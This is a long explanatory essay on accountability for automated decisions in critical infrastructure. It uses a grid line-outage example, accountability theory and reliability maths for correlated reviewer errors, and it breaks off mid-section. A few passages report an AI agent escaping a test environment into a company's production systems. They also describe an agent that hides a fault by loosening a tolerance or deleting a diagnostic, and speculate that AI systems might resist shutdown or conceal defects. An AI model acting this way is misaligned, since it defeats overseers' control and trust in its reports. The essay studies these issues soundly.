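# Accountability for automated decisions in critical infrastructure: what a second, independent signature adds

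## What a second signature is and where infrastructure decisions are automated

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as electricity, water, gas, transport and communications, whose failure endangers many people or halts essential services. Operators have used software for decades to calculate and raise alarms, and a growing share of that software now proposes what to do next. Usually a person or another program reviews the proposal. For some decisions, a rule or the operator's own policy also requires a second signature, which is a recorded approval by a separate checker. The action may not proceed without it.

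### A line outage, worked through

Imagine three identical transmission lines that carry power from one region to another, each with a limit of 500 megawatts (MW). One of them needs new insulators. Grid software recommends taking that line out of service on Wednesday, when the forecast flow between the regions is 480 MW.

The recommendation is based on the load each line would carry, which is 160 MW with all three in service and 240 MW with one out. Grid operators also have to allow for a further failure while the crew is at work. In that case the last line would carry the whole 480 MW, which is tight but acceptable at 96 per cent of its limit.

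*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) gives a fair picture of the information grid-control software works from, although its grid is simulated. The controller receives the layout of the network, the flow on each line, a forecast of demand and renewable output for the next hour, and the time left before each scheduled outage. It then simulates candidate actions and compares the results. Overloads matter because they spread. In that benchmark, a line disconnects after too many consecutive steps above its limit, or at once if the load passes a higher threshold, and its flow then moves to the neighbouring lines. Software of this kind can propose an action and log its inputs, but if a limit is wrong in the data, every simulation will use the wrong limit.

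Suppose one limit is wrong. On Monday an inspector found a damaged joint on one of the two lines that will stay in service, and the maintenance department cut that line's limit to 400 MW. The department recorded the new limit in its log, but no one has updated the control room's database. If the healthy line failed on Wednesday, the damaged one would carry 480 MW, 80 MW over its limit, so it would trip and the regions would lose their connection.

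The operator on duty is the first reviewer, the person or program that reviews a recommendation in the ordinary course of work. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes this work at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid. Operators and engineers there validate the details of maintenance requests, compare them with internal records and run simulations. CAISO handles hundreds of outages a day, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, and staff in several departments gather the relevant data by hand from multiple sources. The operator in the example can ask for another day, refuse or rerun the simulation, though she will get 96 per cent again if she uses the limits in the database. She records her decision.

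In this example, the Californian procedure has an added second checker, a reliability engineer from another department. He has the request and the forecast, and he also reads the maintenance log. The control room may not open the line until he approves the request and the record shows his name, the time and the data he used. He finds the 400 MW limit in the log, recalculates and withholds approval, whereas an engineer without the log would have signed. The work moves to a night with a forecast flow of 350 MW, when the damaged line would reach 88 per cent of its reduced limit in the worst case.

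The software's proposal in this story is an automated recommendation, which takes effect only if someone or something accepts it. An automated action, such as a relay disconnecting an overloaded line, needs no acceptance. Assurance is broader than either signature. It means evidence and argument, examined by someone other than the producer, that a system or decision is acceptable. The engineer's recalculation is assurance about one outage. A test report on the grid software, which an outside laboratory examines before installation, is assurance about a system that will make thousands of recommendations.

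### What a second signature is not

A backup component is easy to mistake for a second check because both are called redundancy. A spare server keeps the service running when the main one crashes, but with the same program and the same data it would make the same recommendation.

A confirmation prompt doesn't count as a second signature either. The person who just made the decision answers it with the same information, so it can catch a misclick but not a decision based on an outdated limit.

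A second signature has to come while the signer can still refuse the decision. An audit after the event may be independent and thorough, but it comes too late to do this. An auditor who reads the file in December can find the 400 MW limit, ask the operator to explain herself and improve the procedure, but by then the line has been out of service and the regions have run the risk.

The manager who approves without checking is the hardest case, because the record still shows a second name, a time and the power to refuse. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, distinguishes involvement that improves decisions from involvement that is a formality. It also gives an example of the opposite defect, scrutiny without power. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40 per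 cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. For infrastructure, *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security risks of advanced AI, concludes that human control must be designed and exercised, "not assumed from nominal override authority".

### Automation bias and common-cause failure

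Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid, including when it raises no alert, instead of checking other available information. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced readers. The size of the effect may differ in a control room. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US infrastructure security agency and partner agencies in seven countries, lists the risk that operators who rely too heavily on AI will miss safety-related information whenever the AI misses it. Frequent agreement with a machine does not by itself show bias, because the machine may be right. But if a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the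 decision is effectively automated, and the EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. A second checker's file contains both the software's number and a colleague's approval of it, and each can sway him towards approving.

In a common-cause failure, two safeguards fail together for the same reason. Two pumps on one power supply stop when the supply fails, and two reviewers who rely on one database are both wrong when the database is wrong. In the example, any number of further engineers would have missed the stale limit if they had consulted the same table. AI can add shared causes that are harder to see. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, observes that one family of generative models increasingly writes software, defends it and tests it for flaws, so a weakness common to the family could pass through all three stages. The concentration of computing in a few cloud companies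 may be another shared cause, since two checking programs from different suppliers may still run in the same data centre. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cite several large cloud outages as demonstrations of the risk of such concentration.

### Where AI advises

Most AI tools in the energy sector so far have produced forecasts, Latitude Media notes. ERCOT, which manages 90 per cent of the Texas electric load, describes two such tools already in service in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). They predict how much charge the grid's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, over horizons from two hours to a week. Neither tool switches anything on or off, but a faulty forecast can still do damage because people and programs downstream take it as given, as everyone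 in the line-outage example did with the 480 MW figure. ERCOT lists emergency advice from large language models, such as when to cut demand, only as a possible future use.

Conventional optimisation programs did the calculations for dispatch, which means deciding how much each plant generates, long before the current wave of AI. ERCOT found that faulty input data to its dispatch program caused most pricing anomalies in its real-time market, and that some problems could escape its rule-based checks for more than six months. It is developing a machine-learning tool as a check to find such problems sooner.

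GridOptions is closer to the line-outage example. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It identifies lines that may become congested up to 24 hours ahead and offers several plans to prevent the congestion, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. People choose the plan and do the switching. Its designers preferred a range of options to a single recommendation that an operator can only accept or reject, partly to reduce over-reliance on the tool. The Swiss federal railway's control system similarly gives its traffic managers routing options in real time. In air traffic management, too, people still bear ultimate responsibility for safety.

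Advice from language models has come closest to the control room in maintenance. CAISO's *2025 Year in Review* confirms that the Californian grid operator began a pilot that year with the software supplier OATI. One component of the tool, called Genie, scans outage requests and their free-text notes for discrepancies, another looks for similar outages in past records, and a third drafts nightly summaries. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan state that the operators keep the final decision and that the suggestions "will remain advisory". CAISO already used a suite of OATI applications, which made integration easier, but an operator who checks a suggestion in another OATI program may be relying on the same supplier twice.

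Equipment inspection, early fault detection and outage management are the most mature applications among US utilities, according to T&D World's *Deloitte*, which reports on an April 2026 survey of executives at 60 companies. Pipeline leak detection is similar. The software compares what enters a pipe with what leaves it and raises an alarm if the two differ. A person then decides how to respond, unless the alarm is set up to operate a valve automatically.

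### Where AI acts

Automation without a reviewer is most common close to the equipment, where there is little time to ask anyone. CISA and its partners sort AI uses by their distance from the physical process. Closest to it, some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models to balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state. Farther away, models mostly alert operators or recommend maintenance, and large language models belong mainly in business networks.

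"Self-healing" distribution networks, an older kind of automation, locate a fault, isolate the damaged section and restore supply to the customers around it, often using fixed rules rather than a learned model. T&D World's *75% of Utilities Face 'Higher Operational Risk'* reports that only 12 per cent of utilities had fully deployed such systems, based on a 2026 survey of 141 North American utility and energy professionals. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in infrastructure, would limit full automation to similar tasks, namely routine operation and the instantaneous stabilisation of physical systems, and keep people in charge of high-consequence decisions.

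Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that companies are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some are exploring AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own initiative, in battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, a security firm that gains when operators worry about this, and he gives no count of installations. But his account fits what the practitioners interviewed in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) expect. Almost all of them described human approval as the current default, and many expected a gradual move to supervision. One, who supported human approval for the energy industry, spoke of gradually releasing the human from that role as confidence grew.

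An AI system that drafts a patch for a control program has made a recommendation if an engineer must approve the release. If the release pipeline installs the patch automatically, the system has acted on every machine that receives the patch.

### How far adoption has gone

Pendleton and colleagues argue that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, but that few guardrails have emerged. They also expect AI to gradually displace human labour, which would leave people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course.

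The survey figures are better evidence that the energy industry is adopting AI than of how far adoption has gone. Every utility in the Deloitte survey was piloting or deploying traditional AI, and 38 per cent were piloting or deploying AI agents, but those categories include both small trials and working systems. In an October 2025 survey of more than 160 energy executives, cited in Power Magazine's *Empowering the Grid*, 96 per cent called AI a strategic focus and 42 per cent were still exploring it or at an early stage. The documented tools for decisions that switch major equipment mostly give advice.

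*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that nobody will be able to approve each step if agents take on longer chains of action. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. Second signatures would then be scarce, so it matters what each one adds.

A second signature might add accountability, meaning that an identified party must explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. This is hard to do without a usable record. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. A second signature might also reduce errors. Either can happen without the other. An engineer who approves the Wednesday outage because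 he relied on the stale database is answerable for the decision but has caught no error. If a program compared the database with the maintenance log every night, it would catch the error without making anyone answerable for the outage.

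## What it means to be accountable for a reviewed decision

Someone who is accountable, in the narrow sense, owes an explanation and may face consequences. This sense comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article about European governance, and writers on algorithms have since adopted it. In political speech, "accountable" is mostly used to praise conduct that seems open, fair or responsible, which is too loose a sense to settle whether the reliability engineer in the line-outage example is accountable for his signature. Bovens calls the party that owes the explanation the actor, and the party that can question and judge the actor the forum. A forum can be one person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body such as a court, a parliament or an audit office.

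This rules out some arrangements that look like accountability. If the grid company posts every outage approval on its website, it becomes more transparent, but no one in particular has to read the approvals or ask about them. If a director orders the engineer to refuse all outages in August, she controls his conduct, but he doesn't have to explain anything. Consequences only have to be possible. They can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like bad publicity, and a forum's veto over what the actor wants to do also counts. Bovens avoids the word "sanctions" partly because many forums approve of what they examine, and some reward it.

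The engineer may have to answer to several forums at once. Bovens lists political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, which tend to apply different criteria, so the engineer could satisfy one and fail another. A court would ask whether he broke the law, a professional body whether his recalculation met engineering standards, and a regulator whether the company followed its own procedure.

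Accountability in this sense comes after the event, whereas a second signature comes before it. The two are compatible because the engineer is first a forum and then an actor. On Tuesday, the operator justifies her request to him, and he can question her figures and block the outage. On Thursday, he must justify his own approval or refusal to a manager or regulator. Bovens describes the same double role for ministers, who hold civil servants to account and then answer to parliament. He also notes that some parliamentary committees make ministers defend their position before they leave for Brussels. But if the engineer approves or rejects a form without asking the operator anything, he controls the outage without holding her to account.

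### Cause, blame and liability

In another version of the story, the engineer signs without ever seeing the maintenance log. On Wednesday the healthy line fails and the regions lose their connection.

The causes of this outcome include the operator's request, the engineer's signature, the software's recommendation and the failure to update the control room's database. Each passes the usual test for a contributing cause, as stated in *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), because the outcome would not have happened without it. The test doesn't show which cause was the most important, or that anyone deserves blame.

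A person is to blame for a harm only if they caused it and were at fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes this analysis from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. The operator used the limits her employer gave her, so she may have caused the separation without being at fault. A maintenance planner who was supposed to tell the control room about the new limit, and forgot, was at fault.

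Liability is the legal question of who has to compensate whom, and the answer depends on the jurisdiction. A company might have to pay its customers even if none of its employees did anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook answerability, the duty to give an account.

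The engineer has that duty even if his explanation clears him. He would have it even if the healthy line had held on Wednesday and no one had noticed anything, because a regulator could still ask why the regions had run the risk. The duty can also fall on people who did not cause the harm. Cooper and colleagues argue that blameworthiness is almost always enough to make someone an accountable actor, but that institutions also designate people because of their position or their ability to explain. A director can owe the regulator an account of an outage she had never heard of. A second signature assigns this kind of duty in advance. It does not settle who was at fault, so a company would be wrong to treat it as an admission of fault.

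### Many hands

Many officials contribute in many ways to a government's decisions, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, calls this the problem of many hands. He defends personal responsibility against the two usual answers, which place responsibility at the top of the hierarchy or on everyone collectively. In his 2017 version, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

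Thompson is strict about excuses. "If I hadn't signed, the engineer on the next shift would have" fails because it would excuse the next engineer too, and then no one would be responsible. Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. The engineer did not have to know about this joint, but if competent engineers know that control-room databases lag behind maintenance logs, he should have asked for the log. "I had no choice" usually means that the choices were unpleasant, and here the engineer could have left the worn insulators up for another week.

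A required second signature makes one part of accountability easier to establish. If an outage needs both approvals, either signer could have stopped it by refusing, so neither can say that their approval made no difference.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in a 1996 essay, which she revisits in a paper with Cooper and colleagues. Many hands is the first of her four barriers to accountability. The second is that people treat "bugs" as unavoidable, so no one answers for a stale number in a database. The third is that people blame the computer, as the operator would if she said only that the system had shown 96 per cent. The fourth is that software companies own their products but disclaim liability for them in their licence terms.

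In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, objects to the description of this as a model that "went rogue". That description blames the computer, but people at OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced exploitation, reduced its refusals and relied on containment that failed, and they can explain those choices.

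Being strict about excuses doesn't solve the whole problem. Thompson concedes that the harm an organisation does is often out of proportion to the combined faults of everyone in it. He proposes naming overseers in advance who must monitor how the organisation works and, where necessary, change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this, everyone knows who is accountable. He admits the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by adding more hands, with more precisely defined responsibilities.

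That is a good argument for a second signature, but it also sets a demanding standard, because the signature must state what the signer checked. An example is "The reliability engineer has compared the limit of every remaining line with the maintenance log." "Approved by reliability engineering" adds a name without defining a responsibility. Someone must also be accountable for how new limits are transferred from the log to the database, which no signature on a single outage covers.

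### Learning systems and the responsibility gap

The problem of many hands is that there are too many candidates for responsibility, but Matthias worries in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there may be none. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine answers for what it does. But if a machine learns, neither can in principle predict its future behaviour, and Matthias concludes that neither can bear moral responsibility or liability for it. He argues that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the claim as a matter of degree: the less people can directly control or intervene in a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

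An engineer who reviews an automated recommendation has to judge the proposal in front of him, and he can reject it. He doesn't need to foresee what the software will propose next month, so the software's unpredictability doesn't mean he has lost control.

Accountability is harder to assign for automated actions, since no one reviews them one by one, but people still decided to install the system and set its limits. Thompson holds that executives may have to answer for a specific mistake they could not have foreseen, if mistakes of that kind were probable. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, similarly places authority over automated operations in the earlier approval of objectives, thresholds and permissions. Whoever gave that approval can explain it.

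This reply is weakest when the signer cannot evaluate what he signs. The engineer can calculate the load on one remaining line by hand. But if a learning system proposed forty switching operations across a region, and he could assess them only by running the same system again, his approval would be close to a formality, and the accountability gap would return despite his signature.

### The moral crumple zone

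A car's crumple zone absorbs the energy of a collision. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human position that, in AIhub's summary, absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. Hill draws on her analysis to warn against holding the visible operator responsible when effective control lies elsewhere. The operator in the control room fits this description because her name is on the request but she had no access to the log. An inquiry that stopped with her would leave the gap between the log and the database in place.

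A second signature can expose more people to blame for failures they had little power to prevent. If the engineer who signed second had no more information than the operator who signed first, the company can now blame two employees for the same bad data.

AIhub criticizes Elish's account, arguing that people in this position also do the corrective work that prevents most failures, and that others then credit the AI with the resulting reliability. When the engineer in the original story finds the 400 MW limit, nothing goes wrong on Wednesday, and someone reviewing the software's performance might count the week as trouble-free.

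The best reply is to match what each person must explain to what that person controlled. Hill argues that answerability should be proportionate to influence and control, and that different roles may be responsible for commissioning a system, maintaining its evidence, approving its use and acting on its output. Bovens gives medical discipline as an example of this in practice, where a tribunal tries to establish how far the individual physician's performance met professional standards. In the control room, the operator would answer for her calculation, the engineer for his comparison with the log and a data manager for the link between log and database. A record of refusals and corrections would also show what each person prevented. However, establishing all this requires an investigation, which takes more effort than blaming the nearest person.

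### The argument for a second signature

The case for a second signature as a source of accountability rests on three premises:

1. It identifies a particular person who approved the decision.
2. It creates a record of that person's reasons.
3. It gives that person the power to refuse.

The conclusion is that a forum will have someone to question about the decision. Each premise is true of only some signatures.

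The operator had already signed, so the forum had someone to question before the engineer became involved. The engineer's name adds something only if the forum can ask him a question that the operator couldn't answer, such as what he checked that she did not. If he saw only her file, he checked nothing that she had not, and his name just adds another person to blame.

A second signature can make matters worse if each signer relies on the other. The operator may forward a doubtful request because an engineer will review it, and the engineer may sign because an experienced operator has already run the simulation. Each can then blame the other, although neither examined the limit. Experiments are needed to determine whether people actually reduce their effort in this way. But the procedure can at least remove the excuse by giving each signer something different to verify, or by making each answerable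 for the whole decision regardless of what the other did.

A signature shows that someone agreed to a decision, but it doesn't explain why. Hill writes that authorisation is "more than obtaining a signature" and points out that a record can identify the signer without explaining the grounds they accepted. Those grounds may also have changed before they reached the signer, through what Hill calls "qualification attrition", in which assumptions, doubts and conditions drop out as people and programs summarise one another's work. For example, an analyst might write, with moderate confidence, that an option is best if demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. The person who decides might then read only that "analysis identifies Option A as optimal", although no one along the way made an obvious mistake.

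On a grid engineer's screen, "The last line would reach 96 per cent of its limit, if the forecast is right and the limits in the database are current" can appear as "secure, 96 per cent". Hill calls the result a formation–authorisation gap, the difference between the grounds that a sound commitment needs and those that the person authorising it can see, understand and challenge. A short summary need not create this gap if it keeps the conditions that matter. Hill offers this as a theory and has not measured how often such gaps occur, but it suggests that the form should state the assumptions and the signer should record which of them he checked.

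The formal power to refuse may have little practical value. Hill notes that a recommendation can take effect by default and that an approver may lack the capacity to question it. An engineer may also have the right to refuse but work for a manager who holds delays against him. Thompson gives the example of officials who regulate oil companies while looking for jobs in the industry. He adds that legitimate goals create pressure too, since increasing energy supplies can conflict with safe drilling. Pressure can also favor refusal. If the engineer has to explain his approvals but not his refusals, refusing is the safest course for him, and the worn insulators stay up. A forum should therefore examine refusals as well.

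Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also requires a forum. A company can collect names, reasons and refusals for years without anyone reading them. A forum can also decline to use the information it has. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 interviewed hundreds of people but deliberately assigned no individual blame. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson considers the decision understandable but damaging.

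A second signature can give a forum a second person worth questioning if that person had something of their own to check, recorded what they found and could have refused to sign.

### Does oversight excuse the system?

The argument so far assumes that the software will be used. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) asks whether a human check should make a system acceptable. He surveyed 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Washington State, for instance, lets public agencies use facial recognition in certain cases if people meaningfully review high-impact decisions.

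Most of the research Green reviews suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. He concludes that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. They also let vendors and agencies shift accountability onto lower-level staff, which makes them an officially approved form of the moral crumple zone.

His alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, begins before anyone uses the system. The agency must justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It may not use the algorithm until that justification has received public review and approval.

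A second reviewer is a form of human oversight and needs the same justification as any other. A grid company that answers doubts about its software by adding another signer should first show that the software suits the task and that such signers catch faults operators miss. A conscientious engineer who finds a stale limit every week can also make a badly maintained system look safe. He sees one outage at a time, and his signature gives him no way to say that the company should repair the data link or stop using the tool, so someone has to count his refusals and act on the total.

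Green's pessimism about reviewers may not fully apply to infrastructure. His main examples come from courts, policing and welfare, where officials make decisions about people's lives under conflicting goals. The engineer, by contrast, compares a number with a log, one of which is out of date. The demand for a prior justification still applies, because it doesn't depend on how good the reviewers are. Public approval would have to work somewhat differently, because a detailed account of a grid's control software could help an attacker, but a regulator could examine the confidential parts.

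### Can software sign?

A program can log its inputs, produce an explanation and answer further questions, which are several of the things Bovens expects of an actor. DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that a program still cannot be accountable, because it does not bear consequences. An operator who disables a safety check knows when she decides that she may lose her job or her professional standing. A program has neither to lose. Engineers can retrain it, restrict it or shut it down, but these are repairs to an artefact, and the prospect of them gives the program no personal stake when it selects an action. DeBardeleben uses the term "accountability asymmetry" for this mismatch, in which the software selects the action and the people and institutions around it bear the consequences.

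His example is an agent assigned to fix a failed physics simulation. It could make the run finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or by removing the diagnostic that shows the problem. A scientist could do the same, but she knows she may have to answer for it later. A better model might predict that the change would hide a fault, but it would still face no consequences for making it.

If future systems came to care about their reputation or continued operation, penalties might deter them. DeBardeleben accepts that this is possible in principle but doubts that it would be an improvement, since such a system might resist shutdown or conceal defects to keep its authority. A more practical objection is that we already hold people and organisations responsible for an autopilot's design and use without holding the autopilot itself accountable. He largely agrees, but argues that liability takes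 effect only after the damage unless the company has turned it into controls that work beforehand.

The contrast between people and programs is less sharp than it first appears. DeBardeleben himself says that the pressure on people is often weak and not always fair. Bovens counts organisations among the actors that can be accountable, even though a company cannot go to prison. But Thompson points out that when a forum penalises an organisation, its individual members suffer the consequences and individual officials have to respond. A program has no members who could be held to account in this way. Hill also argues that producing an explanation on request is not the same as holding an accountable position, accepting evaluation or providing a remedy.

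A program may therefore run a check and even block an outage, but its approval counts towards accountability only if an identified person or organisation answers for relying on it. How well the program finds errors is a separate question.

### Conditions for an accountable signature

Thompson's two grounds of excuse, ignorance and compulsion, explain most of the conditions a signer needs. An engineer without the relevant information or competence can plead ignorance, and one who has no time or cannot safely refuse can plead something close to compulsion. A record of reasons and a forum allow someone else to test the plea. If a condition is missing, the signer still has a duty to explain the decision, but part of that duty moves to whoever could have supplied what was missing.

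| Condition | In the line-outage example | Who owes an explanation if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The engineer can read the maintenance log as well as the request and the forecast | Whoever decides what the engineer can see |
| Competence | He can calculate what the last line would carry after a further failure | The manager who appointed him |
| Time | He has long enough before Wednesday to do the calculation and ask questions | Whoever set the deadline |
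| Power to refuse | The control room cannot open the line without him, and he does not suffer for saying no | Whoever overrode or pressured him |
| Record of reasons | He writes down the limits he used, their date and any remaining doubt | The engineer, or the author of a form that asks only for a name |
| Forum | A designated body examines approvals and refusals, asks questions and can impose consequences | The company's directors, or the regulator that allowed the arrangement |

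The conditions can conflict. Thompson wants overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but he observes that the most useful knowledge of an organisation often comes from years of experience and friendships inside it. For example, the engineer who best understands the maintenance log may have worked with the crew that keeps it. He is more likely to notice a missing entry, but may find it harder to refuse his former colleagues.

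## How much a second check reduces missed errors

The operator and the reliability engineer will each approve some faulty recommendations, however careful they are. The number that gets past both depends on how often each misses a fault and on whether they tend to miss the same ones.

### The chance that both checkers miss

Suppose grid software makes 10,000 recommendations in a year, 100 of them faulty. The operator approves 10 of the faulty ones, so her miss probability, the chance that she approves a faulty recommendation, is 10 per cent. The engineer's is also 10 per cent. If his misses are independent of hers, he misses a tenth of the 10 faults she missed, so only 1 gets past both.

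If both checkers read the same database, the second will also miss most of the faults that the first missed because of an outdated limit. Multiplying their miss probabilities then gives far too low a figure for the chance that both miss a fault. The correction uses the correlation between their misses, ρ (rho), which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and, for checkers with equal miss probabilities, 1 when they miss exactly the same faults.

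Statisticians define the correlation as the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. If pA and pB are the two miss probabilities, the covariance is the chance that both miss minus pA·pB. The standard deviation of an event with probability p is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging the definition gives:

P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

With equal miss probabilities, this simplifies to p² + ρp(1 − p). One checker with a miss probability of 10 per cent lets through 10 of the 100 faults. Two let through 1 if they are independent, 5.5 if ρ is 0.5 and 9.1 if ρ is 0.9. The engineer alone would catch 90 of the 100 faults in all three cases, so his individual record does not show how much he adds. That depends on his miss probability for faults the operator has already missed, which is 10, 55 or 91 per cent in the three cases.

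Correlation between two checkers' errors increases missed faults by a larger factor when the checkers are good. If each misses 1 per cent of faults, together they would miss 1 in 10,000 if their errors were independent and about 50 in 10,000 if the correlation were 0.5.

The company can't estimate ρ from its ordinary records, because a fault that both checkers miss goes unrecorded until something goes wrong. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, a proposal for grading the independence of AI audits, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) accept that testers can estimate the dependence only if they know from another source that a fault is present. The grid company could plant 100 known faults among its requests. If each checker missed 10 of them, including 5 that both missed, the estimate of ρ would be about 0.44, although with so few joint misses the true value could be well above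 or below that.

### The cost in wrong refusals

Either signer can also stop a sound recommendation by mistake. If each wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the 9,900 sound recommendations, a single signer would stop 495. Two signers whose wrong refusals are independent would together stop 9.75 per cent, or about 965.

In the best case, the second signature catches 9 more faults and holds up 470 more sound jobs, about 52 for each fault. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, it catches only 4.5 more faults and holds up about 104 sound jobs for each. That may be worthwhile if the fault could separate two regions and the delay means one more week with worn insulators. It would not be worthwhile for routine requests that the control room can reverse in a minute. Wrong refusals can also coincide, for instance if both checkers refuse every outage in a heatwave, and the total number of sound jobs held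 up is then lower than 965.

A second checker who misses exactly the same faults as the first does some harm, because they catch none of the 10 remaining faults but reject some sound recommendations. The share of faults among approved recommendations therefore rises from 10 in 9,415 to 10 in 8,945.

### THERP's five levels of dependence

*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) gave nuclear engineers a way to estimate how often one person's error would lead to another's. The handbook was a draft for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the final edition followed in 1983. In its method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), an analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence between two tasks. Each level has a formula for the chance that the second person errs after the first has erred.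 In the formulas, N is the second person's error probability without any dependence.

| Level | Chance of a second miss after a first | With N = 10% | Faults past both, out of 100 | Equivalent ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 1.5 | 1/20 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3 | 1/7 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 5.5 | 1/2 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10 | 1 |

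The last column follows from the joint-miss formula. If each checker misses an error with probability p, the chance that the second misses it after the first has is p + ρ(1 − p). When ρ is 1/20, this equals (1 + 19p)/20, which is THERP's formula for low dependence. Values of 1/7 and 1/2 give the formulas for moderate and high dependence.

The match fails when the two people miss faults at different rates. Suppose the operator misses 10 faults in 100 and the engineer, working alone, would miss only 1. High dependence implies that the engineer misses 50.5 per cent of the 10 faults the operator missed, or about 5. That is impossible if he misses only 1 altogether, so N can't be his overall miss probability in such a case. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, compared THERP with the full range of probabilistic dependence and found that its levels do not span that range consistently.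 For example, it has no level between 1/7 and 1/2, which is a wide gap for an analyst.

The fractions are conventions rather than measurements of particular people. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026) write in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* that traditional methods still typically rely on predefined levels or multipliers. Under newer NRC guidance, analysts first identify what could link two errors, then model how the first error changes the conditions for the second.

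### Shared causes and the beta factor

Engineers who design backup equipment often start with what would cause a component and its backup to fail together. The beta factor (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its backup. Karl Fleming published a model of this kind for redundant safety systems in 1975, and Ghanem and Al-Bander apply it to auditors.

The beta-factor model also applies to the two signers. Suppose the operator misses 10 of 100 faults, 5 of them because of stale limits in the control room's database. The engineer uses the same database and so misses those 5 too. β, the share of misses with a common cause, is then 0.5. On the other 95 faults, the two miss independently, each with a probability of about 5.3 per cent, so on average both miss about 0.3 of a fault. In total, about 5.3 of the 100 faults get past both signers.

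A third engineer with the same database would reduce that to just over 5, and adding more such engineers could never bring it below 5. A single engineer who reads the maintenance log instead, and misses 10 per cent of faults for unrelated reasons, would leave only 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander derive the general rule that one independent reviewer leaves fewer misses than any number of reviewers who share a cause of error with the system, provided that cause alone produces more misses than the independent reviewer would leave.

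IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, gives an expected range of 0.005 to 0.05 for β, the share of failures that affect both checkers at once, in programmable equipment that engineers have deliberately made diverse. If β is 0.05, two checkers who each miss 10 per cent of faults would together miss 1.4 per cent. We can't assume a rate that low for two people who sit at neighbouring desks and read the same screen.

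### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

It is easier to stop two checkers from sharing a database than from thinking in the same way. Software engineers once hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes, so that several versions of a program could check one another. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs' results differed. This resembles requiring two signatures, since a disagreement stops the train.

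*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 random test cases, each program ran on a million more, for which a separate, heavily tested program supplied the right answers.

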